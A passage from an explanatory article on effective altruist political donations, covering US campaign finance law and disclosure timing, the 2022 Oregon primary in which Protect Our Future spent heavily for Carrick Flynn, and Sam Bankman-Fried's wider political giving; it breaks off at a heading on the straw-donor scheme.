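# Effective altruist political donations and the backlash against them

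## Effective altruism and the rules of American campaign money

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and time. Since 2022, donors connected to it have spent heavily on US elections, first for candidates who promised to prepare the country for pandemics and later for candidates who want to regulate artificial intelligence. Their opponents tell voters, reporters and officials who is paying, and argue that the candidate or cause answers to that person. Understanding the dispute requires knowing where the movement's money comes from and how American law lets a rich person spend it on an election.

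### A movement with a few very large donors

The movement goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the idea as treating charity like a math problem and working out which causes did the most good per dollar. Mosquito nets became the standard example because they cost little and can prevent deaths from malaria. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, calculates that the more than $187 million it directed to malaria nets and medication in 2021 saved over 36,000 lives, according to *Inside effective altruism*, a critical 2022 profile in MIT Technology Review.

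By then many members had turned to problems that were harder to measure, influenced by longtermism, the view that people who may live in the far future matter morally as much as people alive now. Since there could be trillions of them, longtermists think protecting their future is among the most important things anyone can do. By this reasoning, preventing an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control matters more than most present-day causes, because either could keep all those people from ever being born. People can also fear AI without accepting longtermism, because the danger might arrive within a decade and threaten people already alive. Many AI safety advocates (people and groups who want rules or research to prevent severe harm from advanced AI) have no tie to effective altruism.

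Thousands of people give a tenth of their salary, but much of the movement's money comes from a few fortunes. Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. By 2022 it had directed $260 million to "potential risks from advanced AI", according to MIT Technology Review. Sam Bankman-Fried practiced what the movement calls earning to give. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated purpose of giving away 99 percent of the wealth he made from it, and planned to donate up to $1 billion by the end of 2022. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

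A third source of money, the staff of AI companies, has grown since. Many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, because they believed that AI could do both great good and great harm. Early Anthropic employees hold shares that have risen enormously in value, and some have pledged to give much of that wealth away.

This concentration is a political liability because a candidate whom the movement supports on a large scale usually has a single benefactor for rivals to attack, unlike a candidate with ten thousand small donors.

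### Hard money, super PACs and nonprofits

Donations made directly to a campaign are called hard money. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which handles civil enforcement of campaign finance law, caps them. One person could give a candidate up to $2,900 per election in the 2022 cycle, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2021–2022*, and up to $3,500 in the 2026 cycle, according to its *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). Primary and general elections count separately, as the law firm Covington notes in *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025), so the 2026 maximum was $7,000 per candidate. Federal law requires campaigns to list by name everyone who gives more than $200.

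A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums urging votes for or against candidates, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. This uncoordinated spending is called independent expenditure. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces super PACs to two court decisions in 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that independent expenditures do not give rise to corruption. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court reasoned from that holding that the government had no grounds for limiting contributions to a group that makes only independent expenditures.

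The courts' reasoning rests on an older case, *Buckley v. Valeo*, in which the Supreme Court argued that when spending isn't arranged with a candidate in advance, a corrupt bargain is less likely and the spending is less useful to the candidate. Candidates have reason to agree that it is less useful, because they are not allowed to choose the message, volume or timing of a super PAC's ads, yet voters may hold the ads against them.

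Coordination means acting in cooperation or consultation with a candidate or party, or at their request or suggestion. Under the FEC's *Coordinated communications*, an ad counts as coordinated only if it meets three conditions. Someone other than the campaign must pay for it. Its content must concern an election, for instance by urging a vote for a named candidate. There must also be a type of contact described in the rules, such as a substantial discussion of the campaign's plans or needs. If a campaign manager tells a super PAC that the campaign cannot afford television in the last week, and the super PAC then buys that television, the ad becomes a contribution, which a super PAC may not make. Information from a public source generally does not count as contact, so a campaign can post its preferred themes on its website and a super PAC can read them there.

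The remaining route is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which covers "social welfare" groups. Campaign work cannot be such a group's primary activity, as the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* explains, though the tax authorities have been criticized for not saying how they measure this. Lawyers commonly treat half of a group's spending as the limit. Because these nonprofits do not have to make their donors' names public, they are the usual source of dark money, which is election spending whose original donors the public cannot see. In the 2012 Senate race in Ohio, the conservative nonprofit Crossroads GPS reported more than $6 million in independent expenditures and no donors for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure*. Litigation over that case led courts to require such groups to name people who give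 in order to influence federal elections, but people who give to a group's general work still go unnamed. Petry (2026), in *Dark Money Strategies Evolve to Keep Funders Hidden*, puts dark money in the 2024 federal races at $1.9 billion or more, nearly double the record from 2020.

On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). The ruling left the limits on individual gifts to candidates in place, and it came after most of that year's primaries. The FEC could not approve enforcement actions at any point in the election year because it needs four commissioners to do so and has two. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reports a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them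 close to the five-year limit for bringing a case. A Senate committee advanced two nominees on December 1, 2026, and their confirmation would restore the quorum.

### What one donor can do with $1 million

Suppose a software founder in California wants to spend $1 million to help one candidate in Oregon's congressional primary of May 17, 2022. The rules and dates in this example are real.

The founder can give almost none of this money to the campaign as hard money. The limit is $2,900 for the primary and another $2,900 for the general election. To raise $1 million in hard money for the primary, the campaign would need 345 people to give the maximum (286 at the 2026 limit). The founder may ask friends to give, but paying them back would be a crime because it would make them straw donors, people who give someone else's money in their own name.

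A super PAC can take the whole million and spend all of it on ads for the candidate. The FEC requires a report within 48 hours once a committee's independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000, and within 24 hours for each $1,000 spent in the last 20 days before an election. These reports show which committee spent the money and whom it supported or opposed. The committee's donors appear in its regular reports, which it files on a slower schedule.

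A 501(c)(4) can also take the whole million, but campaigning must not become its main activity. It can buy ads itself or pass money to a super PAC. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit as the donor and does not name the founder. The Campaign Legal Center's *Dark Money Groups Are Pumping Millions* objects that this practice defeats the disclosure rules for super PACs.

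The date of a gift also affects how soon the public learns of it. For the Oregon primary, committees that file quarterly had to report by May 5 on their finances through April 27, according to the FEC's *Congressional pre-election reporting dates (2022)*. Under FEC rules, a super PAC on that schedule had to file the report only if it had already spent money on the race. Committees that file monthly did not have to report their April donors until May 20, according to the FEC's *May Monthly Report notice for monthly filing PACs and parties (2022)*. Only candidates have to report large late gifts within 48 hours.

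| Recipient of the founder's gift | Gift made April 15, 2022: deadline for naming the donor | Gift made May 2, 2022: deadline for naming the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign (up to $2,900 for the primary) | May 5 | May 4 |
| Super PAC that files quarterly | May 5 if it had spent on the race by April 27, otherwise July 15 | July 15 |
| Super PAC that files monthly | May 20 | June 20 |
| 501(c)(4), for its general work | None | None |

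So in early May the law required the name behind a $2,900 check to be disclosed within two days, while the name behind a $1 million check could stay undisclosed until well after the vote. Even the May 5 reports came late for some Oregonians, because the state votes by mail and was due to start sending ballots on April 28, according to the East Oregonian's *Oregon's "primary month" is a reality check for 2022 campaigns* (2022). New York's primary of June 23, 2026, had the same gap, since the reports due on June 11 covered money only through June 3, according to the FEC's *Congressional pre-election reporting dates (2026)*. Until a filing, the donor or a reporter reveals the name, voters see many ads from a committee they don't recognize, and rivals can speculate about who is behind it.

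### Why the money goes to primaries

In many congressional districts, one party is so strong that its nominee is almost certain to win in November, so the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. Far fewer people vote in the primary than in the general election, and they can't choose by party label because all the candidates share one. Many of the candidates are little known, so much of what voters hear about them comes from advertising. A sum too small to matter in a presidential race can exceed a House candidate's entire budget. Safe seats also appeal to donors whose issue is not tied to either party, because they can help a sympathetic Democrat or Republican without affecting which party controls the chamber.

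Donors can also spend money in a primary to defeat a candidate. Fairshake, a super PAC of the cryptocurrency industry, spent $10 million in 2024 against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*, counts the race among Fairshake's successes. Porter lost to Adam Schiff, who had far more money, so her defeat is weak evidence that the ads decided the race. The spending may still have served as a warning to other politicians.

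Two networks now spend this way to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, a super PAC network with funding from AI investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with a $100 million plan to support candidates friendly to the industry and oppose those who want strict regulation. It works with both parties and hopes to repeat Fairshake's success. The opposing Public First network includes the 501(c)(4) nonprofit Public First Action and allied super PACs that back candidates of both parties who favor AI regulation. The nonprofit has raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

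### How the source of money can hurt a cause

Much of this spending is outside money, meaning campaign money from people or groups with no base in the district, whether they give it to the candidate or spend it independently. Outside-money stigma is the loss of trust or support for a candidate or cause because of who pays. It can work through voters, through local party figures and the press, or through officials, and harm with one of these groups does not necessarily mean harm with the others.

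Voters who notice a donor's money may conclude that the candidate will serve the donor, or simply that something is off. Carrick Flynn drew both reactions in Oregon in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, backed him. One constituent called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds" and another suspected a Russian bot, MIT Technology Review reports. These remarks show that some people disliked the money, but estimating how many votes Flynn lost because of it would take polls, experiments or comparisons between races.

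Local party figures and reporters pay attention months before most voters do. They control endorsements, volunteers and coverage, and they may resent a newcomer whose backers can outspend everyone who has worked in the district for years. They also spread the story to people who would never look up an FEC filing. The "Creepy Funds" remark, for example, came from an interview in a local paper. They are still there after the election, when the donor's next candidate asks for their support.

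A cause that wants laws needs the cooperation of officials, including those it did not help elect. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini interprets such attacks as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. The attacks are only partly an example of the stigma against outside money, since the officials objected more to the movement's ideas and its influence on AI policy than to any campaign donation. But they show how much officials and the public can disagree. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63 percent of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

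## The 2022 Oregon primary: Protect Our Future and Carrick Flynn

The super PAC Protect Our Future spent $24.2 million on House races between February and August 2022, 47 percent of it on a single Democratic primary in Oregon. These figures come from ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*, which lists the purchases the PAC reported to the FEC. In Oregon, the PAC backed Carrick Flynn, a policy researcher who had never run for office. He lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, by two to one.

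### An open seat and nine Democrats

Oregon gained a House seat after the 2020 census. The new 6th District covered Polk and Yamhill counties, the cities of Salem and Woodburn in Marion County, and some of Portland's suburbs, according to KLCC's *Andrea Salinas leads Democrats in early returns for new Oregon congressional district* (2022). The seat had no incumbent. Joe Biden would have carried the district by 55 to 42 percent in 2020, according to Daily Kos' *A major Democratic group is taking sides in a House primary*. Democrats therefore expected the winner of their primary to go to Congress.

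Only registered Democrats could vote in that primary, and the winner did not need a majority. In 1994, a Republican won a nomination elsewhere in the state with 23 percent of the vote, according to the East Oregonian's *Democratic rivals say Oregon’s new congressional district is not for sale* (2022). With nine Democrats running, a newcomer could hope to win with a similar share.

Salinas had served in the state House since 2017 and had the most endorsements, including those of Governor Kate Brown, the Service Employees International Union and the political arm of Planned Parenthood. Teresa Alonso Leon was also a state representative, and Loretta Smith was a former commissioner of Multnomah County. Kathleen Harder was a physician in Salem. Matt West, an Intel engineer, and Cody Reynolds, an Army veteran, had both made money in cryptocurrency and were spending it on their own campaigns. The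 other two candidates, Ricky Barajas and Greg Goodwin, would together win less than 1 percent of the vote.

### Flynn's background and platform

Flynn, then 35, grew up poor in Vernonia, a small town outside the new district, and was homeless for a time after a flood destroyed his family's home. He attended the University of Oregon on a scholarship and graduated from Yale Law School in 2011, according to Ballotpedia's *Carrick Flynn*. VanderHart (2022), in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?*, reports that Flynn then spent five years abroad on legal and human rights issues, studied the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence at the Center for the Governance of AI in Britain, and worked as a researcher at Georgetown University. When the pandemic came in 2020, he moved back to Oregon and settled in McMinnville, in Yamhill County.

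Flynn had begun studying pandemics in 2015 and helped write a policy that became part of a White House plan for preventing them. Congress dropped the plan from the infrastructure bill it passed in 2021. He called this "insanity" and gave it as a main reason for running. But his website listed pandemic preparedness below technology jobs, universal health care and bipartisanship. He also criticized Oregon's land use rules and said that protections for the spotted owl had ruined his hometown's economy.

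Flynn had several ties to effective altruism. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, his former boss at the University of Oxford, was by then awarding biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 Snyder-Beattie published a post on a forum for effective altruists titled "The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)". That was the legal maximum donation for the primary and general elections combined. By one estimate from within the movement, individual effective altruists gave Flynn about $900,000. His campaign raised $1,147,786, according to ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon*, so if the estimate is right, effective altruists supplied more than three-quarters of the total.

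Flynn's ties to the Bankman-Fried family were closer than his opponents could have known in February, though they ran through Sam's brother, Gabe. Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that Sam helped fund and that endorsed Flynn. Michael Sadowsky, the president of Protect Our Future, listed the group as his employer when he personally donated to Flynn's campaign. In an interview with the Portland weekly Willamette Week, *Carrick Flynn Says He's No Instrument of Crypto Cash* (2022), Flynn said he had known Gabe since at least 2019 but had never been in contact with Sam. Flynn's wife had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, during Sam's short time there. Flynn told VanderHart that he hadn't known of the overlap and didn't think she and Sam had ever spoken.

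### The first ads

Protect Our Future launched in January 2022 and announced that it would support candidates who took pandemic planning seriously. On February 22, twelve weeks before the primary, it reported its first purchases for Flynn: $540,600 of television, $815,976 of digital ads and $12,743 of production. Willamette Week's *A Super PAC Continues to Spend Big on the New Congressional Seat* (2022) called the television buy notable for being so early. It calculated that at the same pace, TV spending alone would exceed $3.5 million by primary day, a forecast that was more than $2 million too low.

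Protect Our Future PAC had spent $4,792,963 on the race by March 31, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2022). On April 22 it reported a total of $6,991,211. VanderHart found that the PAC had by then spent more than all the other Democrats in the race had raised or given themselves. No other congressional candidate in the country had attracted half as much outside spending as Flynn.

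Adding up the purchases that ProPublica lists shows where the money for Flynn went over the whole race.

| What Protect Our Future bought to support Flynn | Amount |
|---|---|
| Television time | $5.84 million |
| Digital ads | $2.68 million |
| Direct mail | $0.87 million |
| Radio time | $0.46 million |
| Ad production | $0.44 million |
| Phone calls, yard signs and walk cards | $0.16 million |
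| Total | $10.45 million |

The ads presented Flynn as a friend to seniors, a protector of the vulnerable and a creator of jobs, and repeatedly told his life story. In one, the mayor of Tualatin, Frank Bubenik, vouched for Flynn's interest in the local economy. Bubenik later told a reporter that he and Flynn had never met in person but had had "terrific chats".

Rivals responded to the first television buy. In Monahan's *Cryptocurrency Billionaire's Political Action Committee Spends Early and Big*, West's campaign manager, Robin Logsdon, said that a "tax-dodging billionaire in the Bahamas" had no place in Oregon politics and was trying to buy a seat for "his friend". Flynn's campaign manager, Avital Balwit, answered that Flynn had never met or talked to Bankman-Fried. In March, West filed an election complaint alleging that the timing of the ads showed Flynn had given the super PAC special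 access to his campaign's footage, which would have been illegal coordination. Flynn's campaign denied the allegation.

### Two more super PACs in April

In early April a committee called Justice Unites Us reported spending $846,581 on canvassing for Flynn. It said its purpose was to support Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, and Flynn, who is white, was the only candidate it had spent money on. According to Oregon Catalyst's *Congress 6*, a post on a partisan blog, the committee had formed only on March 22 and reported no money raised or spent in the first quarter. On April 15 it told the FEC that it would switch to monthly reports, with the next due on May 20.

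The switch moved the deadline for naming its donor from May 5, twelve days before the primary, to three days after it.

On April 11, news broke that House Majority PAC was also buying ads for Flynn. The super PAC, closely tied to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, works to elect House Democrats and normally spends against Republicans. Early reports put the purchase at about $1 million. ProPublica's *House Majority Pac Independent Expenditures* lists entries totaling $939,477, for two television buys of $448,800 each and about $42,000 of production. In the ad, the owner of a boxing gym called Flynn a fighter who would "stand up to the Trump Republicans" and tackle climate change and drug costs.

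Daily Kos could find only two earlier primaries in which House Majority PAC had supported a candidate. Both were in California, where the top two finishers advance regardless of party, and Democrats feared having no candidate on the November ballot. They faced no such risk in Oregon. A spokesman, C.J. Warnke, said the committee would do "whatever it takes" to secure a Democratic majority and believed that supporting Flynn was a step toward that. He did not say why Flynn would be a stronger nominee than Salinas or Harder.

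Six of Flynn's eight rivals (Salinas, Alonso Leon, Smith, West, Harder and Reynolds) put out a joint statement the same day (VanderHart, 2022, *National Democrats appear to be picking a favorite*). The next day, five of them took turns reading aloud a statement at the Marion County Democrats' office in Salem that called the effort "a slap in the face to every Democratic voter and volunteer in Oregon". The other two rivals, Barajas and Goodwin, did not take part.

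The protest quickly spread beyond the candidates. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon, who had endorsed nobody, called the intervention "flat-out wrong". Leaders of BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, which had endorsed Salinas, objected that Democrats were spending against a Latina in a state that had never sent a Latino to Congress. Smith accused Pelosi of disrespecting the Black women who had given her a majority. Axios' *Pelosi PAC blasted for meddling in Oregon primary* (2022) brought the dispute to a national audience. Much of the anger concerned race, gender and the party leadership's neutrality, and some of it would probably have arisen over any favored newcomer. But the candidates kept returning to Bankman-Fried. Logsdon speculated that "promises have been made" between his people and House Majority PAC. Salinas told HuffPost that Bankman-Fried had been open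 about wanting to influence cryptocurrency policy and that "one could make a connection there".

Balwit took the opposite view of the same events, saying the campaign's message was resonating with national advocates for pandemic preparedness, advocates for "equity and voter engagement", and Democratic leaders. Those descriptions fit Protect Our Future, Justice Unites Us and House Majority PAC. At the time, it was possible to believe that the three groups had independently chosen Flynn.

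### Crypto, the Bahamas and a stranger from Vernonia

Local coverage in April and May combined complaints that a faraway billionaire was buying the seat and that hardly anyone in the district knew the candidate he was backing.

On May 4 Willamette Week ran a cover story on the first of these, *How Oregon’s New Congressional District Could Become a Colony Ruled by a Distant Crypto Prince*. The article opened with two commercials then running on Portland television, one for Flynn and one for FTX, both backed by Bankman-Fried's fortune. Salon's *“Unprecedented”: Oregon Dems angry after Pelosi PAC and crypto-bro backed newcomer* reports that West had called Flynn the "preferred candidate of billionaires" at the April event in Salem.

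Flynn said he had no background or interest in cryptocurrency. Balwit told Salon that Protect Our Future had chosen Flynn for his work on pandemic prevention and was backing other candidates with strong positions on the subject. David Shor, a Democratic pollster who supported Flynn, told HuffPost he had known Bankman-Fried's circle "when they had no money" and they were already obsessed with preventing pandemics.

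The evidence on why Bankman-Fried supported Flynn favors Flynn's side. Flynn's work on pandemics went back to 2015, people close to the Bankman-Frieds knew him through it, and none of his critics produced a statement or promise from him about crypto. Their suspicion was still reasonable, because Bankman-Fried's company was circulating a list of the regulations it wanted and he did not respond to VanderHart's questions about Oregon. Whatever the reason for the support, a congressman who owed Bankman-Fried his seat could have been useful to FTX.

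Flynn was not the only candidate with crypto money behind him. Willamette Week's *The 6th District Food Chain* (2022) described cryptocurrency as a source of money throughout the contest. By April 27, Reynolds had spent more than $2 million and West close to $1 million, while Flynn's own campaign had spent about $300,000. Unlike Flynn, West and Reynolds had made their fortunes themselves and spent the money under their own names.

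The complaint that Flynn was a stranger had more factual support. He had registered to vote in Oregon at 18 and kept his registration there, but Willamette Week's *Carrick Flynn, Crypto-Backed Candidate in New Congressional District, Has Rarely Voted* (2022) found from his voter file that he had voted in two of the 30 elections open to him in 14 years, the general elections of 2008 and 2016. He did not vote in the 2020 presidential election, though he was living in Oregon again by then. His campaign said that he had spent much of the 14 years out of state and that he had voted in Yamhill County a few weeks earlier. Portland's KGW repeated the finding in a television report that said many Oregon voters were asking "Who is Carrick Flynn?"

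Harder called Flynn a "phantom candidate", and Reynolds said he never attended events in person. Most of his donors were from outside the district. Monahan (2022) looked for the Oregonians among them in *Piecing Through Carrick Flynn's Few Oregon Contributions*. Balwit replied that the first reports missed dozens of in-state donors, many of whom had given too little for the campaign to have to list them.

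Flynn also made some trouble for himself. On a podcast, he said he felt an emotional affinity to Timber Unity, a group of loggers and truckers that had fought Democratic climate bills in the state legislature. He said of the spotted owl, "It's an owl, looks like other owls." Willamette Week's *Democratic Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Says He Has an Emotional Affinity* (2022) reported both remarks on April 25, three days before the state was due to start sending ballots.

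Willamette Week asked Flynn whether it was democratic for a man he had never met to spend $7 million on his behalf. Flynn said he thought his message was resonating and that everything in the ads was true, but he conceded that the system was "not good". One resident quoted in *Six Residents of His District Give Their Impressions of Carrick Flynn* (Monahan, 2022) had grown up in a similar rural town and sympathized with his story, but was stunned by the spending: "You could win no matter what you are with that kind of money."

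### The last two weeks

Protect Our Future spent fastest after the ballots went out. On May 3 it reported spending $1,324,385 on television advertising, its largest single purchase of the race. On May 4 it reported a running total of $10,220,112, up $3.2 million in twelve days.

Salinas had outside money too. BOLD PAC spent nearly $1.5 million in support of her, and the League of Conservation Voters Victory Fund, an environmental group's super PAC, spent just under $200,000. Together they spent about three times as much as her own campaign, which had spent just over $500,000 by April 27. Both were national groups, but they had long records in Democratic politics and supported her under their own names.

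On May 11, six days before the primary, Protect Our Future began to attack Salinas. Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire's Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days* reported that the super PAC had not run negative ads in any of its other races. In a Facebook version of the ad, the PAC called Salinas "a lobbyist for a corporation accused of driving up drug prices". The charge had some basis in state disclosures for 2014 and 2015, which HuffPost had examined in April. They listed Salinas as a lobbyist for Express Scripts, a company that manages prescription drug benefits. Her campaign manager, Shannon Geison, said that Salinas's firm had listed her by mistake and that Salinas had never advocated for any pharmaceutical company.

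The super PAC had spent about $813,000 on the attack by May 13 and spent $935,705 in total. The Salinas campaign used the ads in a fundraising email. It had just released a poll showing her ahead of Flynn by less than the margin of error, though campaigns choose which of their polls to publish.

### The result and the cost of a vote

Salinas led 41 to 19 percent in early returns on the night of May 17. Flynn conceded shortly before 10 p.m. and volunteered to knock on doors for her, according to Monahan's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022).

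Salinas received 26,101 votes, almost exactly twice Flynn's 13,052, according to Oregon's certified count (*May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes*).

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas | 26,101 | 36.8% |
| Carrick Flynn | 13,052 | 18.4% |
| Cody Reynolds | 7,951 | 11.2% |
| Loretta Smith | 7,064 | 10.0% |
| Matt West | 5,658 | 8.0% |
| Kathleen Harder | 5,510 | 7.8% |
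| Teresa Alonso Leon | 4,626 | 6.5% |
| Ricky Barajas | 292 | 0.4% |
| Greg Goodwin | 217 | 0.3% |
| Miscellaneous | 508 | 0.7% |

Flynn came second in all five counties, and his share ranged only from 17 percent in Clackamas County to 20 percent in Yamhill County, where he lived. Salinas's share varied much more, from 29 percent in Marion County to 48 percent in Clackamas County, which includes most of her hometown of Lake Oswego.

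Three super PACs had spent money to make Flynn the nominee. Their FEC filings give this sum:

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Protect Our Future, for Flynn | $10,452,690 |
| Protect Our Future, against Salinas | $935,705 |
| House Majority PAC, for Flynn | $939,477 |
| Justice Unites Us, for Flynn | $846,581 |
| Total | $13,174,453 |

Outside groups spent $13,174,453 to help Flynn, or about $1,009 for each of his 13,052 votes. Excluding the ads against Salinas, they spent $938 per vote. BOLD PAC and the League of Conservation Voters Victory Fund spent about $1.7 million on Salinas, or about $65 for each of her votes. These averages don't show how many people would have voted for Flynn without the ads, or why he lost.

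### What the filings disclosed after the vote

House Majority PAC's April report, due May 20, listed a $6 million gift from Bankman-Fried dated April 4, one week before the committee's support for Flynn became public. After Bloomberg reported the gift, Monahan connected it to that support in *Nancy Pelosi’s House Majority PAC Received $6 Million From Crypto Billionaire*. The gift made up 61 percent of the $9.8 million the committee raised that month. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus, whose candidate the committee was now opposing, had given it a little over $6 million since 2012.

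The dates fit Logsdon's guess about promises, but no public document shows that House Majority PAC agreed to support Flynn in return for the money. The committee spent less than a sixth of the gift on him. Daily Kos had pointed out in April that Bankman-Fried could buy as many ads as he liked through his own super PAC, and suggested that he might be seeking influence inside the party. Party backing might also have made Flynn look less like one man's project. Either motive would explain the gift without proving that the committee made a deal.

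Justice Unites Us PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2022), also filed on May 20, shows a single donation of $896,581.14, received on April 1. Four days later the committee paid a firm in St. Louis $846,581.14 to canvass for Flynn. The donation was exactly $50,000 more than that payment, so the donor probably knew the price of the canvass before sending the money.

The report named the donor as Protect Our Care, a health care advocacy group in Washington, which told Willamette Week it knew nothing about the donation. Justice Unites Us corrected the report only after the paper contacted it. It filed an amended report on May 24 naming Protect Our Future as its only donor and called the original entry a "typo", according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed*. The explanation is plausible, because the East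 Oregonian had confused the same two names in April, when it attributed Bankman-Fried's ads to "Protect Our Care PAC".

Protect Our Future put about $12.3 million into the race, counting its own ads and its gift to Justice Unites Us. All three super PACs that Balwit had cited in April as a sign of Flynn's wide appeal had taken Bankman-Fried's money, two of them within days of starting to spend on Flynn. There is no evidence that Flynn or Balwit knew this. Balwit had told VanderHart that the independent ads were "always a surprise for us".

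House Majority PAC switched its support to Salinas for the general election. ProPublica's *Oregon's 6th District House Race* lists more than $2 million in television ads that it bought against her Republican opponent, Mike Erickson, between October 19 and November 1. The race was closer than Biden's 13-point margin had suggested. Salinas won in November with 147,156 votes to Erickson's 139,946, or 50.1 to 47.7 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Cody Reynolds*.

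## Bankman-Fried's other political money and the criminal case

Almost half of what Protect Our Future spent on House races in 2022 went to Oregon, and the rest went to Democrats in other states. The PAC had raised $28 million by the end of June, including $23 million from Bankman-Fried and $1 million from Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. By one count from within effective altruism, it endorsed 27 candidates, all in Democratic primaries.

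### Safer choices outside Oregon

Flynn was an unusual choice for the PAC. Willamette Week's *Where Else Sam Bankman-Fried Has Scattered His Cryptocurrency Fortune* found in May 2022 that every other candidate the PAC was then spending on had held office.

| Candidate | District | Position at the time | Spending by Protect Our Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrick Flynn | Oregon 6th | None | $10,277,511 |
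| Lucy McBath | Georgia 7th | Member of Congress, running against another incumbent | $1,919,430 |
| Jasmine Crockett | Texas 30th | State representative, endorsed by the retiring incumbent | $1,057,382 |
| Shontel Brown | Ohio 11th | Member of Congress, in a rematch with a Bernie Sanders supporter | $1,010,178 |
| Valerie Foushee | North Carolina 4th | State senator | $982,063 |
| Morgan McGarvey | Kentucky 3rd | Minority leader of the state senate | $971,553 |

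All of these candidates except Flynn won their primaries and went to Congress. They might well have won without the PAC, so their victories don't show that its ads worked better in Texas or Kentucky than in Oregon.

Gabe Bankman-Fried's 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Guarding Against Pandemics, lobbied Congress to fund pandemic prevention. It also supported candidates, including Ritchie Torres, a New York congressman who had publicly promoted the cryptocurrency industry.

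Sam Bankman-Fried gave to the Democrats' national party committees and House Majority PAC. In total, he gave more than $40 million in his own name in 2022, according to Blockworks' *New indictment alleges Sam Bankman-Fried gave more than $100M to politicians*.

Two of his executives were also major donors. Ryan Salame, who helped run FTX's Bahamian affiliate, gave at least $23.7 million in the two years before the midterms, nearly all of it to support Republicans, according to Roll Call (2023). Singh gave $8.3 million, mostly to Democrats.

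The gifts under these three names add up to about $72 million. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2023) puts the political giving before the 2022 election at over $100 million. FTX counted $93 million, according to Schwartz (2023) in *Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX straw donors made tens of millions of dollars*. Dark money could account for part of the difference. Schwartz also reports that Bankman-Fried later claimed he had given as much to Republicans as to Democrats and had done it through dark money. Outsiders cannot check this claim against FEC records.

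### Pandemic prevention or cryptocurrency regulation?

Congress was deciding how to regulate cryptocurrency while Protect Our Future was spending. Bankman-Fried testified about the industry to the House Agriculture Committee on May 12, 2022, five days before the Oregon primary. This gave critics reason to doubt the PAC's stated concern with pandemics.

The best evidence that Bankman-Fried cared about pandemics is that the PAC spent far more on Flynn, a researcher on pandemic policy, than on anyone else. Bankman-Fried could also support pro-crypto candidates through GMI PAC, which openly campaigned for the industry and received $2 million from him. If cryptocurrency had been his only interest, he could have sent the other $23 million there too.

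The rest of the slate is harder to explain this way. Most of the candidates were established politicians running for safe Democratic seats. One effective altruist who examined Protect Our Future's choices argued that the surest way to pass President Biden's pandemic plan was to help Democrats beat Republicans in November, but the PAC spent only in primaries.

Protect Our Future and the industry also backed some of the same candidates. GMI PAC passed $2 million to an affiliate, Web3 Forward, which supported 14 candidates, eight of whom were also on Protect Our Future's slate. Crockett, for example, received $1,324,740 in support from Web3 Forward on top of the $1 million from Protect Our Future. In Florida, Protect Our Future spent nearly $1 million on Maxwell Frost, almost all of it after he announced an advisory council on cryptocurrency.

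The same effective altruist counted 16 of the 27 candidates as friendly to cryptocurrency or useful to the industry because of their committee seats. That count is weak evidence because it included people with only slight connections to cryptocurrency and lacked a comparison with the Democrats the PAC had passed over. The overlap with Web3 Forward is stronger evidence, but two PACs that want to back likely winners in safe seats will sometimes pick the same people.

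The most direct evidence of a crypto motive concerns the gifts made in executives' names. Salame told a confidant in a private message that their purpose was "to weed out anti crypto dems for pro crypto dems" and to do the same among Republicans. Prosecutors quoted the message in the Justice Department's *Superseding Information* charging Salame, and wrote that Bankman-Fried wanted to improve his standing in Washington, raise FTX's profile and win over candidates who could help pass laws favorable to FTX or to his "personal agenda". That agenda could have included pandemic prevention.

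The motive probably differed between sets of donations. Cryptocurrency explains the gifts to GMI PAC and much of what Salame gave, while pandemic prevention better explains the support for Flynn. For most of the other candidates, the evidence fits both motives, since a grateful member of Congress could help with either issue.

### How the straw-donor scheme worked

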